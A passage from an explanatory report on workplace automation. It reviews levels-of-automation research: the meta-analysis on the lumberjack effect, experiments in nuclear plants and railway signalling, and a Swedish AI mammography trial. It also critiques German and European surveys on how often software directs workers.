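| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in normal operation is well supported, but the evidence for the drawbacks is weaker. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, neither the fall in awareness nor the fall in performance after a failure would have reached the usual 5% threshold. Individual studies also disagree. In the moving-boxes experiment, for example, awareness rose with automation.

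The pattern was stronger in six studies where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. For these, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, but the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, since most of the six did not test a return to manual work.

If this boundary is real, it supports the four-stage model's advice to automate information more freely than decisions. It also counts against the idea of a safe middle level, because each increase in automation seems to add some risk. In the warehouse, compulsory routes can be expected to speed up ordinary picking and leave people less able to cope when the software goes down. The rankings can't predict how many minutes the routes would save or lose.

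Endsley's review *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about what is going on and the less likely they are to be able to take over when needed.

### The nuclear control room

Most of the 18 studies used students as participants. Critics of levels-of-automation models had been collecting evidence from nuclear power. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined four experiments conducted in realistic plant simulators.

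In a 2009 experiment, automation took a plant from a cold start to half of full reactor power, and operators supported it when something failed. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant. The researchers searched performance data, simulator logs, video and interviews for moments when operators had lost touch with events. They found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the operators seemed to be in touch, and had specialists examine the 17. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur.

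A 1998 experiment led to a more basic doubt about whether levels of automation can be measured consistently. Specialists had classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check this by counting how many automatic devices were active and for how long, but different formulas gave different answers, and the two researchers could justify almost any classification. The meta-analysis avoids this problem by comparing versions of the same tool, but employers have no such fixed comparison when they want to know how automated a whole job is.

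The other two experiments, both from 2002, tested computerised procedures, which guide operators through a sequence of checks and actions. In a French simulator, more automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning mention several possible reasons for the missing effects: the participants were mostly engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone instead of in crews, and did not have to use the aid.

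They then set both experiments beside four earlier studies of complex work from the meta-analysis. The table shows what happened as automation increased.

| Work and participants | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone routing, military staff new to the task | Worse | Not reported | No difference |
| Control of several drones, active-duty military staff | No difference | Not reported | No difference |
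| Air traffic control, controllers | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Flying, airline pilots | Better | Not reported | Not reported |
| Nuclear procedures, French simulator | Better | No difference | No difference |
| Nuclear procedures, Norwegian simulator | No difference | Not reported | Better |

The drone-routing staff did worse with more automation even when it worked, so reliable automation does not guarantee a benefit either. A finding of "no difference" can also hide detail. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, whose own experiment is described below, report that automation helped the air traffic controllers only when it detected every conflict correctly.

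Jamieson and Skraaning appear to have published the Norwegian experiment in full as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews worked in a simulator of an entire nuclear plant. They tested its pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. Awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. The predicted effects on workload and on handling the fault did not appear.

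Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, mainly because the automation had not failed. The effect concerns what happens when people lose the automation or it gives them bad advice. Here, a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept working. An aid that still works should make a fault easier to handle, so it is not surprising that more of it did no harm.

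They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure performance. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged this in the 2019 paper, but their slides from a year earlier seem to have counted the task results as routine performance. When the plant is faulty and the aid is not, the results can reasonably be labelled as either routine or failure performance, but the label determines which prediction they test.

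Wickens and colleagues also disputed the measure of awareness, which was based on asking operators how important particular readings were in the current state of the plant. They objected that operators can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. A good score might also reflect general knowledge of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning had already defended the measure, arguing that it responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment. That is evidence that it measures something, but it doesn't show that the operators knew what the plant was doing.

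The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, with a statistically significant rise in reported out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because performance had not suffered. Wickens and colleagues thought it deserved more because these questions addressed the issue under study most directly. The ratings are weak evidence of actual errors, but they give reason to doubt that the crews' awareness had simply improved.

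Finally, each condition had only eight crews. Wickens and colleagues argued that this might be too few to detect a real difference in how crews handled the fault. Low statistical power is a less convincing explanation for the rise in awareness, although that result was borderline (p ≈ 0.05).

Wickens and colleagues accept that it remains unclear how far the lumberjack effect applies to real work. The nuclear study doesn't settle this, but its crews showed no sign that having an aid made them worse at handling faults in the equipment around them. That matters in workplaces where machinery breaks down more often than software.

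### Railway signallers

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared three methods that British railway signallers already used. With the manual method, signallers chose every train's route on a screen. With the intermediate method, they could set up fixed routes that trains then followed automatically. With the most automated method, software read the timetable, resolved conflicts between trains and set most routes itself.

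Six signallers from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience there, worked with each method for half an hour in a training simulator. Staff shortages kept the number of participants down. Halfway through each session, a researcher told them that a platform at a busy station had closed, and they had to send trains around it.

| | Manual | Fixed routes | Timetable software |
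|---|---|---|---|
| Performance against the timetable | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Workload before the closure, on a nine-point scale | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

Performance was better and workload lower with more automation, and workload remained lower through the closure. The two automated methods did not differ significantly in performance. Balfe and colleagues suggest that a middle level could provide much of the benefit with less cost and complexity.

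The software's users had the steepest rise in workload when the platform closed. Until then, they had often sat back and watched the screens. They spent about six minutes in every fifteen doing this over the whole session, compared with less than half a minute under the manual method. After the closure, they suddenly had to reroute trains and place electronic reminders on the signals to keep trains from being sent to the blocked platform. Balfe and colleagues interpret the jump as signallers becoming more involved and having to take in more information. This resembles a mild form of the out-of-the-loop problem.

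As in the nuclear study, the main failure was outside the automation. The signallers could not fully trust the software during the disruption, because its rules did not cover every situation, but nobody switched it off. The performance scores cover the whole half-hour, so they don't show how well each method worked after the closure. Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness because they had no validated measure of it for signalling. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experienced staff can benefit from automated decisions, but it gives little evidence about how they would manage without them.

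### AI that informs and AI that recommends

The boundary between analysing information and choosing an action also matters for newer AI systems. A hospital program could point out abnormal blood results or recommend a treatment. If the lumberjack research is right, recommending a treatment is riskier, because the doctor may do less of the thinking needed to notice a mistake.

Many recent experiments don't compare these designs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of AI systems that help people interpret data and make decisions. Many of the systems did the entire analysis, and users could only accept or reject a recommendation, which corresponds to levels 4 and 5 of the ten-level scale. The experimenters assumed that users wanted a finished recommendation and didn't first find out which part of the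 work users needed help with.

Even among studies at level 4, some found automation bias among experts in the subject and others did not. Ziadeh and Knoche blame the conflicting results on poor descriptions of the tasks and too little testing with the intended users. Expertise is another plausible reason. An experienced doctor can often decide on a treatment from the patient's data and use the recommendation as a second opinion, while a student volunteer may have only the recommendation to rely on.

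Recommendations don't always speed people up. According to a U.S. Air Force report that draws on some four decades of experience and research, decision aids increase the time people take to decide, often without the hoped-for gain in accuracy. That makes sense if people have to work out their own answer and then check the machine's. Compulsory instructions appeal to employers partly because they avoid this delay by not requiring the person's own answer.

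A much larger test took place during routine breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 women. For one group, radiologists used AI. For the other, two radiologists read each woman's images without it.

The AI worked at two of the four stages. It marked suspicious areas and scored each examination for risk, which is information analysis. The score then determined whether one radiologist or two would read the images, which is a form of decision selection. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for further tests.

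Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had already shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to the medical news site ecancer.

Unlike the laboratory experiments, the trial measured the net effect of using AI, because its detection rates include the effects of the AI's ordinary mistakes. When an experiment reports routine operation and failure separately, readers also need to know how often the automation fails to judge whether it is worthwhile overall. But the trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the marks on the images and how much from the allocation of readers. It also didn't test how radiologists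 would cope if the AI suddenly became unavailable.

The division of work fits the advice fairly well. Software decides the staffing, and an error there usually means that an image gets one reader instead of two. A person who has seen the images and can disagree with the software still makes the decision that directly affects the patient.

### From the laboratory to the job

The benefit of automation in normal operation is reasonably consistent across groups. It appeared with students, railway signallers, airline pilots and users of the French nuclear simulator, though not in every study of complex work. Worse performance after the automation fails is harder to find among professionals. Only two of the studies in Jamieson and Skraaning's table looked for it, one with air traffic controllers and one in the French simulator. Neither found a difference, but few experiments have taken a familiar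 aid away from experienced staff without warning.

Laboratory conditions could make that effect look smaller or larger than it would be at work. In the moving-boxes trials that tested failures, the automation was off for three minutes out of ten, so the students had good reason to expect it to stop. Workplace software may run for months without trouble, which gives people far longer to stop checking it. But the students had also only just learned the task, whereas a signaller with five years' experience wouldn't forget how the railway works after fifteen minutes of leaving it to the automation.

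The consequences of overriding the computer also differ. A student risks a lower score, while a picker may risk a warning from a manager. That risk may matter more than attention or awareness in whether the picker speaks up, and experiments on those two can't capture it.

Machine-directed work is also largely missing from these experiments. The moving-boxes taxonomy had no level for it, and the signallers and radiologists still made important decisions. A closer test would have software choose each step and a person carry it out, then make the software fail in different ways. If it stopped, a warehouse picker would need to know which items were still missing from the order. If it sent the picker to the wrong shelf, the picker would need to know what the customer had asked for. A handheld device that shows only the next shelf location gives even an alert picker neither piece of information.

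## The German survey that found a mismatch

Few experiments have studied people who carry out a computer's choices, but in 2019 German researchers asked thousands of employees how often technology gives them instructions. Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022) analysed the answers in *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*. They concluded that in workplaces, technology makes a substantial share of the decisions while people still carry out the actions, contrary to what the models recommend.

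The researchers work at BAuA, Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, and focused mainly on workers' wellbeing. The levels-of-automation models are mostly about how well people perform, so the survey is only a limited test of the models' advice.

### Who took part

The survey is called DiWaBe, from the German for "Digitalization and Change in Employment". BAuA designed it with three other German research institutes, including the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), which now provides access to the data. Interviewers questioned people by telephone, and IAB's *DiWaBe employee survey* (2023) gives the total as 8,345 employees in 2,032 production and service establishments.

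All the establishments had taken part in a 2016 company survey, which used a random sample balanced by region, size and sector. The researchers then selected employees at random, balancing by age, gender and education. The resulting sample is much broader than the students and control-room crews in the experiments, but it leaves out businesses founded after 2016 and self-employed people, such as couriers who take orders from an app.

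Only 16.43% of the people selected took part, and those with more education were much more likely to respond. Niehaus and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to the answers of under-represented groups, to make the results resemble the German private sector. Weighting can't correct for differences between the people in a group who responded and those who didn't. For example, if pickers on the tightest schedules were the least likely to answer the phone, the survey would understate how much instruction pickers receive.

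The analysis covers 6,153 people. It excludes anyone who was over 65, no longer employed, missing important answers, or off sick for 200 days or more in the past year. The last exclusion makes sense because those people had hardly been at work, but it may hide some of the most serious harm to health.

### How often technology gives instructions

About 91% of the sample used information technology at least rarely, and 49% used machines. Interviewers asked about the two separately. A picker's handheld device would count as information technology, and a metal press as a machine.

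The question was "How often does it happen that the technology gives you instructions", with "about the next work step" as an example. People answered on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"). The average was 2.28 for information technology and 2.24 for machines, which Niehaus and colleagues describe as between "rarely" and "sometimes".

These averages don't show how many people work under frequent instruction. The standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers varied, were 1.25 and 1.29. Given these and the averages, anywhere from about 8% to about 33% of people could have answered 4 or 5, so machine-directed work could be normal for a fairly small minority or a large one. For example, two invented distributions fit the information technology figures equally well. In the first, 37% answer 1, 23% answer 2, 21% answer 3, 13% answer 4 and 6% answer 5. In the second, 44% answer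 1, 48% answer 3 and 8% answer 5.

The differences between groups were modest. For information technology, the average fell from 2.57 among people without qualifications to 2.11 among those with degrees. Manufacturing jobs had the highest average of any sector, at 2.41. Master craftspeople and technicians reported more instructions from machines (2.35) than any other qualification group, which surprised the researchers because these jobs are usually less standardised. Women reported more instructions from machines than men did (2.42 against 2.18).

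The qualification figures are inconsistent and should be read with some caution. The table of answers includes 1,308 master craftspeople and technicians who used information technology, but the sample description has only 881 people in that group in total. One table may classify people by their own qualifications and the other by what their job requires.

### What goes with more instructions

Niehaus and colleagues used linear regression to test whether people who received instructions from technology more often also described their work differently. A coefficient is the average difference in an outcome for each one-point difference in how often people received these instructions. The table shows the coefficients that the paper marks as statistically significant.

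| Outcome | Instructions from information technology | Instructions from machines |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same work steps | +0.138 | +0.139 |
| Freedom to organise one's own work | −0.133 | −0.054 |
| Freedom to choose how to do a task | −0.118 | −0.064 |
| Influence over working speed | −0.094 | −0.090 |
| Influence over the amount of work | −0.057 | −0.058 |
| Physical stress | +0.109 | No clear link |
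| Multitasking | −0.030 | No clear link |
| Interruptions | No clear link | +0.035 |
| Information overload | No clear link | +0.094 |
| Physical exhaustion | No clear link | +0.090 |
| Feeling drained | No clear link | +0.064 |
| Emotional exhaustion | No clear link | No clear link |

A picker who always gets instructions from a handheld device is four points higher on the scale than one who never does. The coefficient for repetition is 0.138, so the first picker's expected repetition score is 4 × 0.138, or about 0.55 points, higher. The sample is large enough to estimate this difference fairly precisely, at between 0.47 and 0.63 points.

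The association between machine instructions and repetition is estimated precisely, but it is small. The standardised coefficient, with both answers measured in standard deviations, is 0.179. Squaring it gives about 0.03, so differences in instructions correspond to roughly 3% of the variation in repetition, though this calculation is exact only for a regression with a single predictor. The same calculation gives about 1% for machine instructions and physical exhaustion.

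Repetition differs by 0.55 points between "never" and "always", a little over half a standard deviation, which a worker might well notice. The difference explains only a small share of the overall variation because most people are much closer together on the scale.

The evidence linking machine instructions to interruptions is weaker than reported. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001, but the coefficient is only about twice its standard error, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. The analysis also includes 24 coefficients, so about one would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance even if instructions had no link with anything.

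### Why machines and information technology might differ

Instructions went with less job control for both technologies, but with exhaustion only for machines. Niehaus and colleagues discuss this using several theories of work stress, including the demand-control model that Robert Karasek published in 1979. In Karasek's model, the strain of a job depends on how much it demands and on how much control the worker has, including the variety of tasks. The two combine to give four kinds of job:

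| | Much control | Little control |
|---|---|---|
| **High demands** | Active: good for health and learning | Stressful: the worker is overloaded |
| **Low demands** | Quiet: little strain, but little learning | Passive: the worker is underused and loses skills |

The model fits the results for machines fairly well. People who received more instructions from machines had less control and more information to deal with, which put them closer to a stressful job. They also felt more physically exhausted and drained. A press operator who has to respond to several warning lights might be in this position.

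Karasek's model fits information technology less well. Workers who received more instructions from it reported less control and slightly less multitasking, which suggests a passive job. But Karasek expected passive jobs to harm health too, and receiving more instructions had no clear link with any of the three measures of burnout. These workers also reported more physical stress, which is a demand, but not more physical exhaustion.

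Niehaus and colleagues suggest that people who work with information technology may start with more control, so losing some does not leave them with harmfully little. They also consider the job demands-resources model, a broader theory by Evangelia Demerouti and colleagues in which resources such as support from managers can make up for a lack of control. Both explanations are plausible, but Niehaus and colleagues did not test them. They related instructions to each outcome separately and did not examine whether demands and control together predict exhaustion.

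The difference between the technologies also needs its own statistical test, because one result can be significant and the other not even when they are nearly the same size. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the gap in physical exhaustion is real, at about three times its standard error, and that the gap in feeling drained is borderline, at about twice its standard error. The calculation treats users of the two technologies as separate groups, although at least 40% of the sample used both.

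### Instructions may not be the cause

Each person was surveyed only once, so the results can't show what happened to anyone's job after new technology arrived. Niehaus and colleagues still conclude that working conditions changed for the worse. An equally good explanation of the results is that employers find it easiest to automate instructions for jobs that were already repetitive, as a picker's was with a paper list.

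The kind of job could also explain the link with physical stress. Manufacturing workers and people without qualifications received the most instructions from information technology, and they probably also lift and stand more than graduates. The paper mentions control variables, which are meant to separate such influences, but doesn't list them, so readers can't tell whether it compares people in similar jobs.

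Niehaus and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They point out that their study did not randomly assign employees to workplaces, and that the cause might be how a particular technology was designed or introduced rather than the fact that it makes decisions. They rate how well their results apply elsewhere as "medium".

They also cite contrary evidence from a study by Fréour and colleagues (2021), in which experts, managers and ordinary users described their work in an organisation that was introducing digital technology. When technology chose the actions in tasks that needed little expertise, workers felt more autonomous because they had more time for valuable work. That may depend on whether the employer gives them valuable work to do, since a picker who saves ten minutes on route planning may just have to pick more orders.

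All the answers are people's own descriptions of their work. Someone who dislikes their job might exaggerate both the instructions they get and their exhaustion, which would create a link between the two. The results are somewhat reassuring because emotional exhaustion did not rise with instructions from either technology, as it probably would have if unhappy people had answered every question negatively.

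Careless or inconsistent answers have the opposite effect. Random errors in the question about instructions would push the regression coefficients towards zero however many people took part, so the real links could be somewhat stronger than the published ones. Niehaus and colleagues say that random errors largely cancel out in a large sample, which is true of averages but not of these coefficients.

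### Who decides and who acts

The claim of a mismatch rests on the question about instructions. Niehaus and colleagues treat the answers as a measure of the decision stage in the four-stage model. But very different divisions of work could lead someone to answer "often", as these invented examples show:

| Worker | Who makes the decision? | Who carries it out? | Can the worker refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
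| A picker whose device shows one compulsory location at a time | Software | The picker | No |
| A delivery driver with a satnav | The driver, with the software's advice | The driver | Yes |
| A press operator whose machine signals that it needs more metal | The machine | The operator loads the metal, and the machine does the pressing | Only by stopping production |
| A clerk whose screen lists jobs from a manager | The manager | The clerk | Depends on the manager |

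Only the picker clearly matches the pattern that Niehaus and colleagues describe. The clerk's software only passes on a decision that someone else made. Many workplace instructions are probably like this, because an engineer or manager decided on the steps long before the software displayed them.

The survey also didn't measure who carries out the work. Even if people act on the instructions they receive, those instructions may cover only a small part of the task. This is a particular problem for the half of the sample who used machines, since production machines exist largely to do physical work. In the press operator's job, for example, much of the action is automated rather than left to people.

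Niehaus and colleagues have some indirect evidence. They suggest that less multitasking, together with more physical stress, may mean information technology has taken over decisions and left people to concentrate on physical work. But those two links correspond to only about 0.2% and 1% of the variation, and physical jobs that have always involved one task at a time would produce the same pattern.

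The question also did not distinguish advice from orders. Another German study came closer. *Associations between digital and automated work and psychosocial outcomes* used data from the Gutenberg Health Study and measured the demands of digital work with six questions, including one about technology that workers cannot influence. Even that question would not fully distinguish the two, since a worker may be unable to change the software but still free to ignore it.

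The claim that a substantial part of automation happens at the decision stage also requires a comparison with the other stages. Niehaus and colleagues report how often technology gives instructions, but not how often it gathers information, analyses it or carries out actions. If a factory's machines do nearly all the physical work and occasionally tell someone what to do next, most of its automation is at the action stage.

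The survey is also limited as evidence about AI. Niehaus and colleagues say the systems were not purely AI-based, and a fixed sequence of instructions needs no AI. The interviews took place three years before ChatGPT appeared. BAuA's *Digital Transformation and the Changing World of Work (DiWaBe 2.0)* presents a later wave from 2024 as a source for research on AI.

### What the models say about human decisions

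Even a perfect measure of who makes decisions would show a mismatch only if the division of work it recorded went against the models' recommendations. Niehaus and colleagues argue that, under the models, people keep some decision-making power at every level except the highest, full automation.

The statement isn't true of the ten-level scale that grew out of Sheridan and Verplank's work. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts without asking anyone, and at level 6 the person has only a limited time to stop it. Kaber and Endsley's taxonomy doesn't fit the statement well either, because the computer alone selects the action at levels 8, 9 and 10, although people can still contribute options at level 8 and watch the system at level 9. The statement is therefore true only if "some power" includes making suggestions or stepping in when something goes wrong.

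The four-stage model has no single highest level, and it can describe the arrangement that Niehaus and colleagues say departs from it. The compulsory warehouse order is an example. Whether that arrangement goes against the model's recommendations depends mainly on how serious the errors would be and whether the worker can refuse, neither of which the survey covers.

Niehaus and colleagues also describe the models' advice as more uniform than it is. They say Kaber and Endsley found the best performance at low to intermediate levels. In the moving-boxes experiment, that was true of the number of boxes students worked on, but the fewest boxes reached the centre at levels 7 and 8. In one passage, Niehaus and colleagues say that having time to respond is a condition for automating a decision. Parasuraman and colleagues meant the reverse, and gave the example of a nuclear reactor lowering its own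 control rods. Elsewhere, Niehaus and colleagues correctly say that automation suits situations that need a very quick reaction.

Their best argument concerns workload. The four-stage procedure tells designers to change the level of automation if it would overload people, and people who received more instructions from machines reported more information overload. If the instructions caused the overload, a designer following the procedure should have chosen a different level. Information technology had no such link to overload and was associated with slightly less multitasking. The survey's most consistent result was lower job control, which the procedure doesn't ask designers to consider.

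### Less control with both technologies

The survey's strongest evidence is about the jobs themselves. Niehaus and colleagues measured five aspects of control, including repetition, for each of the two technologies. In all ten results, more instructions went with less freedom or more repetition. Each link is small, but such a consistent pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Niehaus and colleagues infer that the software either adds to the supervisor's control or gives tighter instructions than the supervisor did. If it merely replaced a supervisor and gave the same orders, they reason, workers would have no less freedom than before. This is possible, but the survey would give the same result if the jobs had always been tightly controlled. Ruling that out would require comparing similar jobs with and without the software, or following the same workers as it was introduced.

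The survey shows that instructions from technology were already an ordinary part of German working life in 2019, including for people with degrees, and that the employees who received the most instructions also reported the least say over their work. Safety authorities therefore have good reason to pay attention to machine-directed jobs, whether or not those jobs break the models' rules. Having no say over the route, pace or order of the work is a problem for a picker even if the software's decisions are excellent.

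## Later surveys of workers and employers

Surveys since 2024 differ widely on how common machine-directed work is. AI regularly assigns tasks to about 3% of German employees, while most firms in four large European countries have some kind of software for instructing workers. These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The best single estimate is probably the roughly 10% of EU workers who say they have to follow automated instructions from a device, which is closer to the lower figure.

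### AI use and AI direction in Germany

BAuA and its partners ran a second wave of the German survey, DiWaBe 2.0, between July and December 2024. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers. Of the 98,049 employees selected, 9,835 completed the questionnaire, mostly online, and 9,410 of their responses were usable. The questionnaire defined AI as programs and machines that independently perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence.

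| What employees reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Using AI at work at least occasionally | 64% |
| Using it often or always | 20% |
| AI regularly assigns their tasks | 3.3% |
| AI regularly sets their working hours | 2.5% |
| AI evaluates their performance | 0.9% |

Using AI and being directed by it are therefore mostly separate experiences. More than 80% of AI users worked with text tools such as ChatGPT or the translation program DeepL. Someone who uses DeepL to translate an email still decides whether to send it. Only about a third of AI users said their employer had introduced their main tool.

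The 3.3% figure may be somewhat too low. Low-skilled employees are about 35% of the German workforce but gave only 6.6% of the interviews, or roughly 650. Weighting raises their share to 31%, so each of them counts nearly five times. If the busiest of them tended not to respond, the effect on the total would be large. Employees also had to judge for themselves whether a system was AI, and a warehouse picker can't easily tell what kind of program chose the next shelf.

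The figures don't show that machine-directed work has declined since 2019, because the earlier question covered instructions from any technology.

### Why direction by AI clusters in certain workplaces

AI assigned tasks mainly to people whose employer had introduced their main AI tool. Arntz and colleagues compared both these people and those who had found their main tool themselves with employees who did not use AI. The table shows the differences in percentage points after allowing for occupation, industry and other personal and workplace characteristics.

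| | Employer introduced the main tool | Employee found the main tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI assigns tasks | +8.8 | +1.7 |
| AI sets hours | +6.8 | +2.3 |
| AI evaluates performance | +3.2 | +0.5 |

A rough calculation from these estimates suggests that people with tools introduced by their employer make up about a fifth of all employees but about 60% of those whose tasks come from AI.

Some of this clustering is nearly true by definition. Employees may start using a chatbot on their own, but they are unlikely to install software that gives them orders. If AI directs a picker all day, the picker will probably name that system as the most important AI tool, and the employer will have introduced it.

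When Arntz and colleagues compared AI users in the same establishment, the differences in task assignment, hours and evaluation were no longer distinguishable from zero. Suppose a warehouse uses AI to assign every order. One picker names the order system as their main AI tool, and a colleague names a translation app. Only the first counts as having an employer-introduced tool, but AI assigns tasks to both. Comparing the two would show no difference in task assignment, although comparing their warehouse with one that has no such system would show a large one.

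Arntz and colleagues therefore attribute the overall differences mainly to how establishments organise work. The comparison between coworkers is less precise, since 3.3% of this sample is only a few hundred people, spread over many workplaces. It can't rule out that some employers use AI to direct some of their staff but not others.

### More autonomy and more pressure

BAuA reports that employees who had increased their use of AI over the previous five years had more job autonomy but also more intense work. It found no statistically significant link between AI use and health. ZEW's *Employees Use AI*, a summary by one of the research institutes involved, adds that the employees whose AI use had increased had more freedom to choose their tasks but more pressure from deadlines and performance targets, and more often felt unable to cope with the amount of information.

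In 2019, by contrast, people who received more instructions from technology reported less control. Both results can be right, because the earlier question was about taking instructions from technology, while most AI users in 2024 had tools that they directed.

Autonomy may also make people more likely to use AI, since those who can organise their own work find it easier to experiment with a new tool. The researchers controlled for occupation and demographic characteristics, but two accountants may have very different amounts of freedom. The results are therefore weak evidence that AI gives people more control, and they provide little information about the small group whom AI directs.

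### Firms that have tools for instructing workers

In *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, summarises its survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. Managers reported whether their firms had any of 15 kinds of tool. Four of these instruct workers by assigning schedules, activities or clients, or by providing task instructions. Some of the others monitor workers, for example by tracking their speed or location, and some evaluate them, for example by setting targets or keeping a leaderboard.

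| Firm has at least one tool to | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct workers | 69% | About 90% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | 67% | About 90% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | 35% | About 90% | 11% |

The European figure for instruction is about twenty times the share of German employees whose tasks come from AI. One reason is that the European figure is a share of firms, while the German figure is a share of employees. If a firm of 200 people has software that directs ten pickers, the whole firm counts in a survey of employers, but only 5% of its staff count in a survey of workers.

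The definition is also much broader, covering software that only partly automates a manager's task and software that doesn't use AI. A firm counts if it has just one of the four kinds of instruction tool. If a quarter of firms had each kind, independently of the others, 68% would have at least one. Firms that buy one such tool probably tend to buy others, so the true share for each kind is likely to be higher than a quarter, but it could still be well below 69%.

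Managers and workers also know different things. If a manager uses software to draw up a rota and then pins a printed copy to the wall, the staff may never learn that a program was involved. Workers are better placed than managers to say how often they ignore the software. The American answers may also be unreliable. More than three-quarters of US managers said their firm had ten or more of the 15 tools, and some may have agreed to everything on the list.

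Finally, a firm can have a tool whose output nobody has to follow. De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025), in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament, conclude that most current applications assist human managers rather than fully automate their decisions. A program might suggest which picker should take an order and leave the choice to the shift manager. This is level 4 on the ten-level scale if the manager is counted as the person, but the picker may have no choice whether or not the manager follows the suggestion.

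About 60% of the managers thought the tools improved their decisions, partly because they had more information and autonomy. But 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. A picker who wants to challenge an instruction may therefore have to raise it with a manager who can't explain it.

Surveys of firms also disagree with one another, so counting firms instead of workers cannot fully explain the differences. In the OECD survey, 79% of managers in the four European countries reported at least one tool of any kind. De Micheli and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of European enterprises in which only 14.5% used algorithmic management. According to Desmarais (2025) in Euronews, a study by the research agency Visionary Analytics for the European Commission found that about a quarter of workplaces automated decisions that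 managers used to make. The countries and samples differ, but the wide range is probably mainly due to how each survey defines algorithmic management. The OECD attributes its high overall figures to its broad definition.

### What European workers say

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked workers about instructions more directly. Its contractor called 70,316 people aged 16 to 64 on their mobile phones in all 27 EU countries between October 2024 and January 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. In every question, a device could be a computer, tablet, smartphone or app.

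| Question, in paraphrase | EU | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Does a device automatically allocate your rosters or shift hours? | 24% | 23% |
| Does a device automatically allocate your tasks? | 21% | 22% |
| Must you follow automated instructions from a device to complete your work? | 10% | 7% |
| Does a device automatically determine how fast you must work? | 5% | 4% |

The question about following instructions comes closest to measuring machine-directed work. It uses the words "have to", which should exclude most drivers who take advice from a satnav. Pickers who must follow a machine's instructions would count.

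Far fewer workers must follow automated instructions than receive tasks from a device. In Finland, the shares are 4% and 35%. A repair technician whose phone shows the next customer's address may be free to decide how to fix the boiler. In the four-stage model's terms, software has chosen the job but left most of the decisions within it to the technician. Surveys that cover only task allocation therefore overstate how many people work like the picker.

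The German answers also help to explain the low figures in DiWaBe 2.0. In the Joint Research Centre's survey, 22% of German workers said that a device allocated their tasks, while in DiWaBe 2.0 only 3.3% said that AI regularly did so. Both surveys covered workers at about the same time, so the gap can't be due to a difference between firms' and workers' answers. Some of it may come from the samples, since the Joint Research Centre included self-employed people, and from the word "regularly", which would exclude some cases. The main reason is probably that most of the software that allocates tasks is not AI, or that workers don't think of it as AI.

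The Joint Research Centre's wording has the same weakness as the 2019 question. It does not distinguish between a device that makes a decision and one that only passes on a person's decision. If a manager types next week's shifts into an app and the app sends them to workers' phones, some will probably say that a device allocated their hours. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues intended to measure decisions made with little or no human input, but the questions interviewers read out did not include that condition.

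### Eurofound's survey of working conditions

Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, asked about computer programs in its 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which involved more than 36,600 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) reports that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of employees in the EU, allocates tasks to 18% and determines the working hours of 10%.

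The figure for tasks is close to the Joint Research Centre's 21%, but the figure for hours is less than half of its 24%. The difference in hours may be due to the wording of the questions. A rota that arrives through an app comes "via a device", but an employee who knows the manager wrote it has less reason to say a program determined it. Eurofound's question is therefore probably the better measure of who decides hours.

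Workers can answer yes to Eurofound's question even when the program does not decide alone. Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026), a chart from the same survey, counts workers who say that a program does the task to a large extent or to some extent, so it could include those whose manager corrects a rota drafted by software.

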